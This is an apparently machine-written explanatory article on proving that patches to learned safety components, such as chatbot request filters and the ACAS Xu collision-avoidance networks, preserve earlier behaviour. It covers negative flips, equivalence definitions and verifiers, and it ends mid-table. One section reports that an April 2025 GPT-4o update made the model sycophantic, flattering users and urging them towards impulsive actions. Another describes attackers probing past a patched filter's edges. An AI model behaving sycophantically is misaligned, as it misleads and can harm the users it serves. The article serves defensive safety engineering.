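# Formal guarantees that a patch to a learned safety component preserves earlier behaviour, and why they are hard to obtain

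## How a patch to a learned safety component can break what worked

A learned safety component is a part of a system that is meant to prevent or detect harm and whose behaviour comes from trained parameters, or weights, instead of written rules. Examples include a filter that flags harmful requests to a chatbot and a neural network that recommends how an aircraft should avoid a collision. When someone finds a mistake in such a component, the owner usually wants to patch it, that is, to make a targeted change without building a new component. The patch may fix the mistake, but it may also undo something the component used to get right, which engineers call a regression.

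Ideally, the owner would have a proof before release that the patch causes no regression. Such proofs are hard to get for learned components, partly because of how a network stores what it has learned.

### A filter and a collision-avoidance network

A request filter is a classifier that scores a piece of text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes one that the AI company Anthropic built for production use, to stop its chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes while it writes its answer. Exchanges that the probe scores as suspicious go on to a second stage that uses more computation. In a trial on live traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

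A bad patch can make a filter miss harmful requests it used to catch or block legitimate ones it used to allow. Both errors are possible because harmful and legitimate requests often share a topic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight filter, therefore specifies for each topic both the behaviour to block and the contexts to leave alone, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion.

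The aircraft example comes from ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a family of collision-avoidance systems. Its designers computed the best advice for millions of situations and stored the results in a table, with a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn). Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that even a thinned-out table took over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. They trained a neural network to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. The network's inputs include the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

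Most research uses an early prototype of ACAS Xu that splits the work among 45 networks. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden nodes, which is tiny by current standards, but *MUC-G4* (2025) still uses the set as a benchmark. The prototype needs patching. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that the compressed system is unsafe, based on an analysis of the network and the moving aircraft together.

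### The kinds of patch

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, sort repairs into retraining, direct changes to weights, and extensions of the network. Owners of deployed systems have two further options, which gives five:

- Fine-tuning: the owner trains the component further, on the failures together with the right answers. The training procedure may move every weight a little.
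- A direct weight edit: a solver or search procedure picks out a few weights and computes new values for them, so that the known failures disappear.
- An added module: the old network stays as it is, and a new piece beside it corrects the output in some cases.
- A threshold change: the scores stay the same and the cut-off moves. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set the threshold of one classifier so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues. Choosing a different percentage after release would be a patch.
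- An activation intervention: while the network runs, an extra step adds something to its intermediate values (its activations) or removes something from them.

Patches vary widely in how much earlier behaviour they can change. A threshold change can move answers in only one direction, since lowering the cut-off never releases anything the filter already flagged. Fine-tuning has no such limit. Fu and Li point out that it guarantees neither that it will fix the known failures nor that it will avoid introducing new ones.

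### Why a small change to the weights travels far

Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in a function that converts feet to metres. Any part of the program that never calls the function runs the same instructions as before. The fix can still affect other parts of the program, because functions share memory and other code may rely on the bug, but she can usually list the callers and check them.

Nobody can list the inputs that a change to a single weight will affect. In a fully connected network, each node takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and then applies an activation function. The most common activation function, the ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each weight therefore helps determine the response to nearly every input. The main exceptions are inputs where the value it multiplies is zero, or where the node outputs zero both before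 and after the change.

A filter small enough to work by hand shows what follows. It reads two features of a request, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and flags the request when

w1·x1 + w2·x2 − 1

is above 0. This is the form of the linear probe in Anthropic's system, with two features in place of a great many. The weights (w1, w2) start at (1, 1). The filter then flags a harmful request A, passes a benign request B, and misses a harmful request M. To catch M, the owner changes the weights to (0.6, 1.4).

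| Request | Features (x1, x2) | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (0.6, 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.2, flagged | −0.04, missed |
| B, benign | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.4, passed | −0.32, passed |
| M, harmful | (0.1, 0.7) | −0.2, missed | 0.04, flagged |

The patched component catches M but no longer catches A, because the patch changed each request's score by 0.4·(x2 − x1). Scores rose for requests with x2 above x1, fell for those with x1 above x2, and stayed the same only when the two features were equal. The owner had one request in mind, but the patch changed the scores of almost all of them.

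The patch could have caught M without losing A. Weights of (1, 1.3) would have scored M at 0.01, A at 0.29 and B at −0.28, but an owner who tested the patch only on M and B would have had no reason to prefer them. Lowering the threshold to −0.25 would also have caught M and kept A, but it would have flagged a benign request at (0.5, 0.3), which no threshold can separate from M because both have an old score of −0.2.

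Fu and Li argue that, for networks in general, restricting a repair to a few weights or one layer does not limit how much the network's behaviour changes, since even a single weight can have a global effect. They add that repairing a new failure can undo the repair of an old one. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, agree that making the smallest possible change to the weights does not guarantee that performance is preserved. They describe a similar problem with retraining, where extra examples from one region of inputs can reduce accuracy in another.

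The aircraft network is a real example. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) mapped which advisory an ACAS Xu network gives for each position of the other aircraft. They found several suspicious regions, including one where the network advised a weak left turn towards the other aircraft. They wrote three patches, each specifying which regions should change and which should stay the same. For most of the patches, changing only five weights met nearly all the requirements. They then examined a situation they had not patched, in which both aircraft flew 50 kilometres per hour faster.

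The improvement mostly carried over. The patch that was meant to make the boundaries of the strong turns symmetrical raised the share of demands met there from 88.9% to 95.6%. But it also put a small "strong right" region into an area where the advice had been "weak left", a change that the percentage alone would not reveal.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested 16 repair methods on image classifiers, using up to five datasets, and counted negative flips, which are inputs that the model classified correctly before the repair and wrongly after it. On average, negative flips made up 1.94% of test inputs for methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model, 1.72% for methods that adjust selected neurons, and 0.94% for methods that work on particular layers.

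Some individual results are more extreme than the averages. A method called HUDD, which retrains on representative failures, improved accuracy on one dataset by about 5% relative to the original model, but 6.59% of the test images went from right to wrong. A cautious search method called GenMuNN caused no negative flips on four datasets, but it also repaired nothing on them. You et al. found no method that both repaired best and preserved everything else. They tested image classifiers, so the percentages do not carry over to request filters, but methods that fix more errors probably break more correct behaviour there too.

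### A regression that the checks let through

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was a whole chatbot model rather than a filter, so the case is only partly comparable to the ones above, but it is useful because OpenAI published its own account of what the checks had shown.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

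Before launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of questions. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update.

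OpenAI's explanation of the cause is tentative. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. If the longer explanation is right, this was a regression in the strict sense, because the update removed a restraint that the old model had, and testing the changes one by one could not have revealed the loss.

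The rollback worked because the previous version was still available and nothing urgent depended on the new one. Rolling back a safety filter may be riskier, because withdrawing a patch that fixed a known vulnerability brings the vulnerability back.

Better tests would have helped OpenAI, and the company has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. But even very large test efforts tend not to measure regressions. Cunningham and colleagues replaced an older pair of classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request, and had people attack both systems. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, so the rate per query fell by about half. This is good evidence that the new filter is stronger overall, but it doesn't show whether the new filter stops every attack that the old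 one stopped.

### What a proof adds to testing

A test checks one input at a time, and a network has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. A formal guarantee covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody thought to test. To get one, the owner writes a property, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network has the property.

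Some properties of the two-feature filter can be checked by hand. One is that the filter flags every request with x1 at least 0.9 and x2 at least 0.3. Both original weights are positive, so raising either feature raises the score. The lowest score in that region is therefore at its corner, (0.9, 0.3), which is request A and scores 0.2. This one calculation proves the property for all of the infinitely many points in the region. The result is a certificate, which records the property, the inputs it covers and the bound (here, that no score falls below 0.2). With the patched weights, the same corner scores −0.04, so A becomes a counterexample, a specific input that violates the property.

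A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier that is sound but incomplete may return "unknown", which is annoying but safe. An unsound verifier is worse than none, because its owner will rely on it. Writers on repair use the same words differently. For Fu and Li, a sound repair is one that fixes the known failures, and a complete method is one that always finds a repair. Soundness in their sense does not guarantee anything about the rest of the network's behaviour.

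*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier for ReLU networks and applies it to the networks of the ACAS Xu prototype. Among other properties, it proves that some of these networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. No number of simulated flights could establish these properties for every position they cover.

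A certificate covers only the exact weights that the verifier examined. Once the owner patches the network, the certificate no longer applies, even if the property still holds. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that without a guarantee in advance, every update to a safety-critical model requires a complete re-evaluation, which is often impractical because of cost, delay or a lack of the original training data. Sotoudeh and Thakur also mention that the data may be missing. If privacy rules make the training set unavailable, the person writing the patch may have little to check old behaviour against.

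A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down, a limit that faster verifiers would not remove. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, let alone a mathematical definition of it. Writing down the property is a larger task for the owner of a request filter, who must state which of the filter's past answers were right and must be preserved by the patch.

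## Stating exactly what a patch must preserve

The owner of a safety component wants a patch to change the wrong answers and no others. A verifier cannot check this requirement until it is written as a statement about inputs and outputs. There are several ways to write that statement, and the same patch can satisfy one and violate another.

### The parts of the requirement

Call the old component f and the patched one g, and let R be the region of inputs where the owner wants a change. A full requirement then has four parts:

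- The repair: for every input x in R, g(x) is an acceptable answer.
- The frame condition: for every input x outside R, g(x) = f(x). The term comes from the verification of ordinary programs, where it covers whatever a procedure must leave untouched.
- The safety properties: g has every property on a stated list, inside R as well as outside it.
- The system: whatever surrounds the component still works when g replaces f.

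The owner needs the list of safety properties because the frame condition does not restrict what a patch can change inside R. For example, if a patch corrects an aircraft network's advice in R, the network must still never advise "clear of conflict" there when an intruder is close and on a collision course.

The system part covers damage that doesn't show up in the component's own decisions. Suppose a patch doubles every score of the two-feature filter. The filter still flags exactly the same requests. But if a more careful second stage reads every request that scores above −0.1, a request that used to score −0.08 now scores −0.16 and never reaches that stage. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) say in *Positive-Congruent Training* that companies update trained models only sporadically, despite steady improvements in the literature, because an update might break later processing steps.

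If the owner left out R, the frame condition would require full equivalence, meaning g(x) = f(x) for every input. No useful patch can meet that, because the old filter passes the harmful request M and an equivalent filter would pass it too. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) studies equivalence for pruning, in which an engineer removes parts of a network to make it smaller and wants it to behave as before. The owner of a patch can use the paper's definitions but has to apply them only to inputs outside R.

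R also needs some slack at its edge, because the score of a ReLU network is a continuous function of the input and cannot jump. Suppose the old filter gives a score of −0.2 all along the edge of R. If g must keep the old scores right up to the edge and flag everything from the edge inwards, its score would have to jump from −0.2 to above 0 at the edge. The owner can avoid this contradiction by leaving a strip around R in which either answer is acceptable.

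### Weaker meanings of "unchanged"

The owner usually doesn't need exact equality, since a tiny shift in a score seldom matters. Researchers have defined several looser requirements, each applying to a set of inputs X.

Under ε-equivalence, the scores may move, but only by less than a fixed amount ε:

|g(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X.

(For a component with several outputs, a norm replaces the absolute value.) Changing the filter's weights from (1, 1) to (1, 1.3) raises each score by 0.3·x2, which is at most 0.3, so the two filters are ε-equivalent for any ε above 0.3. A small ε can rule out the repair. M's old score is −0.2, so no patch can catch M if X includes it and ε is 0.2 or less.

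Top-1 equivalence ignores the size of the scores and asks only that the same class comes out on top:

argmax g(x) = argmax f(x) for every x in X,

where argmax picks the class with the highest score. For the filter, this means that both versions flag the same requests. Neither of these two requirements implies the other. Doubling every score preserves Top-1 equivalence, but the score at (1, 1) moves from 1 to 2. In the other direction, changing the weights to (0.99, 1) moves no score by more than 0.01, but a request at (0.5, 0.502) drops from 0.002 to −0.003 and slips through. Teuber and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between the two definitions in their experiments.

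They also point out that Top-1 equivalence typically fails on any large set of inputs, because pruning always changes some answers. They therefore propose δ-Top-1 equivalence, which protects only the answers that the old network gave with confidence of at least δ:

argmax g(x) = argmax f(x) for every x in X where f's confidence in some class is at least δ,

with δ between 0.5 and 1. Confidence here is the output of the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the filter gives a request the score s, its confidence in "flag" is e^s / (1 + e^s). Confidence of at least δ implies that the top score beats every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), and for δ = 0.6 this margin is about 0.405.

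The patch with weights (0.6, 1.4), which no longer flags the harmful request A, passes this test. It changes no score by more than 0.4, so it cannot reverse any decision that had a margin of at least 0.405. It is therefore 0.6-Top-1 equivalent to the old filter over the whole range of inputs. The guarantee does not cover A because the old filter flagged it with a confidence of only 0.55. A higher δ protects fewer decisions. At δ = 0.75 the required margin is about 1.1, which the old filter never reaches, so a filter that flagged nothing would pass.

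For a detector, a missed danger is often worse than a false alarm. One-sided preservation reflects this:

if f flags x, then g flags x, for every x in X.

The weights (1, 1.3) satisfy this condition everywhere because they never lower a score. A filter that flags every request also satisfies it, so the owner needs a second condition requiring that certain legitimate requests still pass.

The owner can also leave the old component out of the statement and require a named property:

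g(x) is in the allowed set Y for every x in X.

An example is the property that the filter flags every request with x1 at least 0.9 and x2 at least 0.3. With weights (1, 1.3), the lowest score in that region is 0.29, so the patched filter still satisfies the property. Mistakes that f makes elsewhere do not matter, because the property does not refer to f. But two filters can both satisfy the property and disagree on every request outside the region.

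Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a bound on average loss, where the loss φ measures how bad an answer is and the average runs over a probability distribution of inputs x with correct answers y:

E[φ(g, x, y)] ≤ b.

In the experiments, the average loss is one minus accuracy, and the bound has to hold whatever data the owner trains on next. An update that leaves the model unchanged satisfies the definition if the old model was within the bound.

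An average also lets common inputs outweigh rare ones. Since Anthropic's filter flagged only 0.05% of exchanges in its live trial, a replacement that flagged nothing would agree with it on 99.95% of that traffic.

Both patches below catch M. X is the set of all inputs, and the average error weights A, B and M equally.

| Requirement | Weights (0.6, 1.4) | Weights (1, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| ε-equivalence with ε = 0.35 | Fails: scores move by up to 0.4 | Holds: scores move by at most 0.3 |
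| Top-1 equivalence | Fails, at A and M among others | Fails, at M among others |
| δ-Top-1 equivalence with δ = 0.6 | Holds | Holds |
| One-sided preservation | Fails at A | Holds |
| Named property (x1 ≥ 0.9, x2 ≥ 0.3) | Fails at A | Holds |
| Average error of at most one third | Holds: one error, at A | Holds: no errors |

An owner who asked only for δ-Top-1 equivalence and a bound on average error would accept the patch that lost A. Checking either one-sided preservation or the named property would reveal the loss, and neither check needs labelled examples on this filter. For real networks, proving any kind of equivalence can take a lot of computation.

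### Counting the answers that go wrong

Most of these definitions protect the old component's answers whether or not they were right. Yan and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, wanted to protect only the correct ones. They had noticed that an image classifier can improve on average and still produce negative flips, and they defined the negative flip rate on a test set of N labelled inputs as

NFR = (number of inputs that f gets right and g gets wrong) / N.

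A positive flip is the reverse, an old mistake that the new model corrects. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy alone does not determine either rate.

Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the ResNet-152 network that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were changes from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, replacing one copy with the other would cause 5.2% negative flips and no change in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much older network, with ResNet-152 cut the error rate sharply but still caused about 3% negative flips. Keeping the old model would avoid negative flips but leave all its errors in place.

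Their remedy, focal distillation, adds a training penalty when the new model's output departs from the old model's, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. In one ImageNet test, it reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving more weight to the examples the old model got right, without the penalty, raised negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07% on a collection of wildlife photographs. Averaging many networks reduced negative flips the most in the ImageNet test, to 1.70%, but needed about 16 times as many parameters.

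Updated language models can also lose many correct answers while their overall accuracy barely changes. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on for each task on successive versions of several open models, then compared the versions' answers. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong, so about 10.4% went from wrong to right. On PIQA, a test of common sense, accuracy fell from 74.86% to 74.76%, and 11.59% of the answers went from right to wrong.

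Replacing a whole language model is a much bigger change than a patch, so a patch would probably cause fewer flips than these rates suggest. The targeted repairs of image classifiers that You and colleagues tested caused negative flips on about 1% to 2% of inputs. But Echterhoff and colleagues saw more flips when the two versions had similar accuracy, and similar accuracy is what an owner would expect after a small patch.

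Echterhoff and colleagues train the add-on to imitate the new model where the add-on is already right and the old model where the add-on is wrong. This cut the HellaSwag flips by about 40%, to roughly 6%, and raised accuracy to 79.53%. They also want to limit changes from one wrong answer to another, because users learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. That makes sense for a writing assistant but less sense for a safety filter, because the people most familiar with the filter's mistakes may be attackers.

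For components that write text instead of choosing a class, a flip can be defined as any case where the new version's output matches a reference answer less closely than the old version's did. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, 48.96% of dialogue summaries got worse by this measure, although the average score rose slightly. Many of those declines may be trivial. Requiring that no output score lower would probably rule out almost any update to such a component.

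A patch can also leave a safety component's answer to an input correct but make the component easier to attack on that input. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a robustness negative flip. For example, a patched filter might still flag a known request but no longer flag it when an attacker changes a few words. Counting flips only on unaltered requests would not detect this loss. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) is a more recent example of work on reducing flips.

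A flip rate is measured on a finite set of test inputs. The corresponding guarantee would require g to be right on every possible input where f was right. To state this formally, the owner would need a rule that gives the right answer for every input, and with such a rule they might not need a learned component at all.

### Why the frame condition is hard to write

Since nobody can write "keep whatever was right", the practical substitute is "keep everything outside R", which also preserves every undiscovered mistake outside R. Suppose a second harmful request lies at (0.05, 0.8), which the old filter scores at −0.15 and misses. The weights (1, 1.3) give it 0.09, so the patch for M catches it by luck. If R contains only requests close to M, a strict frame condition rejects the patch because of this improvement. Similarly, most of the improvement from Sotoudeh and Thakur's aircraft patches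 carried over to a faster pair of aircraft that they had not patched. An exact frame condition for those speeds would have forbidden that improvement.

Confidence does not reliably separate good answers from bad ones. Teuber and colleagues explicitly assume that the old network and its confidence are trustworthy, which is reasonable when an engineer prunes a network that already works. But someone patching a network already knows that it makes mistakes. If a harmful request lies at (0.1, 0.4), the old filter gives it a score of −0.5 and passes it with confidence 0.62. Under δ-Top-1 equivalence with δ = 0.6, the patched filter would have to pass it too.

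R is also hard to specify, because the owner has usually seen only one attack, or a handful, and wants to stop "this attack and its variants". A common approach is to draw a small ball or box around the known example, but Teuber and colleagues cite the criticism that such regions are not necessarily meaningful. The region may miss a rephrased attack or include legitimate requests. The problem is worse with text, because two requests can have similar wording but very different intent.

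The size of R can also decide whether any patch exists. Suppose the owner of the two-feature filter makes three demands:

1. The filter must flag every request in a box around M, with x1 from 0 to 0.2 and x2 from 0.6 to 0.8.
2. It must still flag everything it flagged before.
3. It must still pass the benign request at (0.5, 0.3).

The new filter flags the corner of the box at (0, 0.6) only if 0.6·w2 exceeds 1, so w2 must be more than 5/3. The old filter flagged every request with x1 = 1 and x2 above 0, however small x2 was, and the new one can match this only if w1 is at least 1. But with these weights, the benign request scores more than 0.5 + 0.3·(5/3) − 1 = 0, so the new filter flags it.

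No choice of weights meets all three demands, even though each one seems modest. If the owner reduces R to the single request M, the weights (1, 1.3) meet all three. The owner could also give up an old flag, accept the false alarm or add a module that is not a weighted sum. A larger network can satisfy more combinations of such demands, but the owner would be less likely to find a contradiction by hand.

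Attackers make R even harder to choose because they adapt to the new component. They look for requests that g misses, so the traffic stops resembling the data the owner used to estimate any average. A requirement that covers every input in a set still holds, whichever of those inputs the attacker chooses. But a strict frame condition also ensures that every attack outside R that worked before will still work, so an attacker who learns roughly where R ends only needs to move slightly past the edge. For a filter under attack, one-sided preservation combined with a list of legitimate requests that must pass is probably a better starting point than "unchanged outside R", because it allows the filter to catch more attacks.

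### The dispute over whether such specifications are possible

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in proofs about AI systems in general, and researchers disagree about whether it can be overcome. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches meant to give AI systems strong safety guarantees.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, describes three components: a world model that describes the effects the AI's output would have, a safety specification that states the property the system must satisfy, and a verifier that checks those effects against the specification. The paper contrasts this approach with current practice, in which testers find examples of unsafe behaviour and developers patch them.

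It names two critiques as the most substantive: *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson, and *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson argues that a proof can only be about a simplified and uncertain model of the world. For example, the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered whether the onboard software would run correctly, but not whether the landing would succeed. He does not expect proofs that a drone will never hurt anyone or that a chatbot will never misinform. Misinformation is hard even to define, since an authentic photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context.

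Dickson describes the proposal's advocates as expecting guaranteed failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal claims less than this, since the specification may itself contain probabilities of harm, and a proof could then establish an upper limit on the risk without ruling out harm. Martinez Suñe adds that an inexact model can still support a valid proof if it errs on the side of caution. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies on it holds as long as the temperature does stay below 50.

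According to the defence, a specification doesn't have to define safety as a whole. An engineer can list the states that a system must not enter, which is a much smaller task than describing everything people value. Or she can require only that the system stay in states from which a simpler backup controller could recover. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead, and the backup takes over if those steps would leave the recoverable states.

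Whether this works outside engineering depends on finding a cautious model that still permits something useful. The defence gives the example of screening DNA for dangerous viruses. The system would refuse a virus's sequence if any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which avoids simulating a whole human body. The defence acknowledges that this rule would also block some helpful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds is far more pessimistic about biology and says that one such proposal would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

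A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Another called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. A more sympathetic commenter thought most of the plan was immature but saw promise in using AI to improve software security.

The two sides disagree less than this language suggests. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, though he does not accept it as a substitute for other safety work. The defence concedes that natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety for a chatbot "seems intractable". It recommends the approach for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. By that standard, the approach is promising for an aircraft network but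 not for a request filter.

Teuber and colleagues observe that specifying what a network should do is at best a partly solved problem, whereas equivalence with an older network is comparatively easy to state. The owner of a request filter can write "everything flagged before is still flagged" without defining harm. But she does need a definition of harm for R, for the safety properties, and for the legitimate requests that must pass, and Dickson's objection applies in full to all three.

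The largest practical test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed direction. It had planned to fund a dedicated team for machine-learning research. ARIA (2025) explains that it departed from that selection process shortly before applications closed, after several AI models in a row had exceeded expectations. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* now emphasises an open-source toolkit with which many AI agents would produce formally verified work quickly and in quantity. Specification remains part of the research, and one guiding question is how to expand the types of system that people can model formally. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the agency now reviews proposals quarterly and expects to support a small number of projects. The current cycle opened on 4 September 2026, and proposals submitted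 after 31 October will go into the next one.

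## Verifying a single network: how it works and how far it reaches

The most direct way to protect a property is to prove it again after every patch. The component's owner keeps a list of written properties, runs a verifier on the patched network, and releases the patch only if every proof succeeds. This method needs neither the old network nor the training data, but it cannot prove requirements that refer to the old component, such as "everything flagged before is still flagged".

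To cover every input in the stated region, a verifier computes bounds on the outputs over the whole region at once.

### Intervals

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of each input and computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, layer by layer:

- At a weighted sum, the lower bound combines each positive weight with the lower bound of its input and each negative weight with the upper bound. The upper bound does the reverse.
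- At a ReLU, any negative bound becomes zero.

For the two-feature filter, which is a single weighted sum, this gives exact bounds. It is the same calculation that found the lowest score at the corner (0.9, 0.3). With more layers, the bounds usually become loose. Take a small network that computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1].

The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so for x in [−1, 1] its true range is [0, 1]. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so interval arithmetic gives each ReLU the range [0, 1] and their sum the range [0, 2]. An output of 2 would require x to be both 1 and −1, but the intervals don't record that the two ReLUs depend on the same input.

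This error is safe because the true range is always inside the computed one. But a verifier using only intervals would return "unknown" for the property that the output never exceeds 1.5, even though the property is true. Splitting the input range at 0 fixes this. For x in [−1, 0], the first ReLU is 0 and the second is in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], the first is in [0, 1] and the second is 0, so the computed output range is [0, 1] for both halves.

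### Straight-line bounds

Linear relaxation avoids some of this looseness by bounding each ReLU with straight lines, which keep track of the input. If the value z entering a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and leaves an upper bound of 1, which is exact without any splitting.

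The lower bound depends on the slopes. If both ReLUs get the same slope, x cancels again and the bound is 0, which is also exact. If the first gets slope 1 and the second gets slope 0, the bound is x, which can be as low as −1. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore tunes the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten this bound. It won the contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

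### Branch-and-bound

Even the best slopes are sometimes not enough. Consider

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for x in [−1, 1].

The output is 0 until x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1.

| Method | Computed range |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 1] |
| Straight lines with the best slopes | [−0.5, 0.75] |
| One split at 0, then straight lines | [0, 0.5], the true range |

A verifier that has to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6 needs the split. Branch-and-bound automates this:

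1. Compute bounds for the region. If they prove the property, the region is finished.
2. If they don't, search for a counterexample, typically by following the gradient towards a forbidden output. If the search finds one, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat the procedure on each part.

Splitting the input range works well when there are only a few inputs. For networks with thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split on a ReLU instead. One branch covers the case where the ReLU's input is negative and its output is zero, and the other covers the case where the input is positive and passes through unchanged. Once every ReLU in a branch is fixed, the network is linear there and the verifier can solve the problem exactly, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. But 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10^90 combinations of on and off, so the method is practical only if good bounds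 close most branches early.

### Why no verifier can be fast on everything

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They translated 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", where each variable can be true or false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of these values makes every clause true.

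One way to build the network is to give it one input per variable, between 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause "a or b or not c", add the node

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, each clause's node is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause nodes, so it is 1 only if every clause is true. The second output is used to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. It is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, and each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

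The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that always decided quickly whether such an input exists would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem is also in the class NP. Anyone who knows which ReLUs are on for a counterexample can quickly confirm that one exists, because the network is linear for that pattern.

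Unless P = NP, no complete verifier is fast on every network, even if it only has to handle a single hidden layer. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the networks people train are hard to verify. It doesn't rule out solving moderately large 3-SAT networks either. The 2025 competition included 100 of these, built from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and Kaulen and colleagues report that three verifiers solved them all.

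Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its answers. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they give the same outputs but are harder to verify, by making ReLUs that were always on or always off switch within the region. The best verifier solved 77.7% of that benchmark. A patch could accidentally make a network harder to verify in the same way. Even if the old network took seconds to verify and the patched one still has the property, verifying the patched one may time out.

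### What the competitions show

VNN-COMP gives each verifier a network, a property and a time limit, on machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Many properties required a classifier to keep its answer when an image changes slightly. Others concerned the stability of controllers, the physical limits of a power grid, or whether a larger input always gives a larger output.

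The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six benchmarks. "Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 64.5% |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 87.5% |
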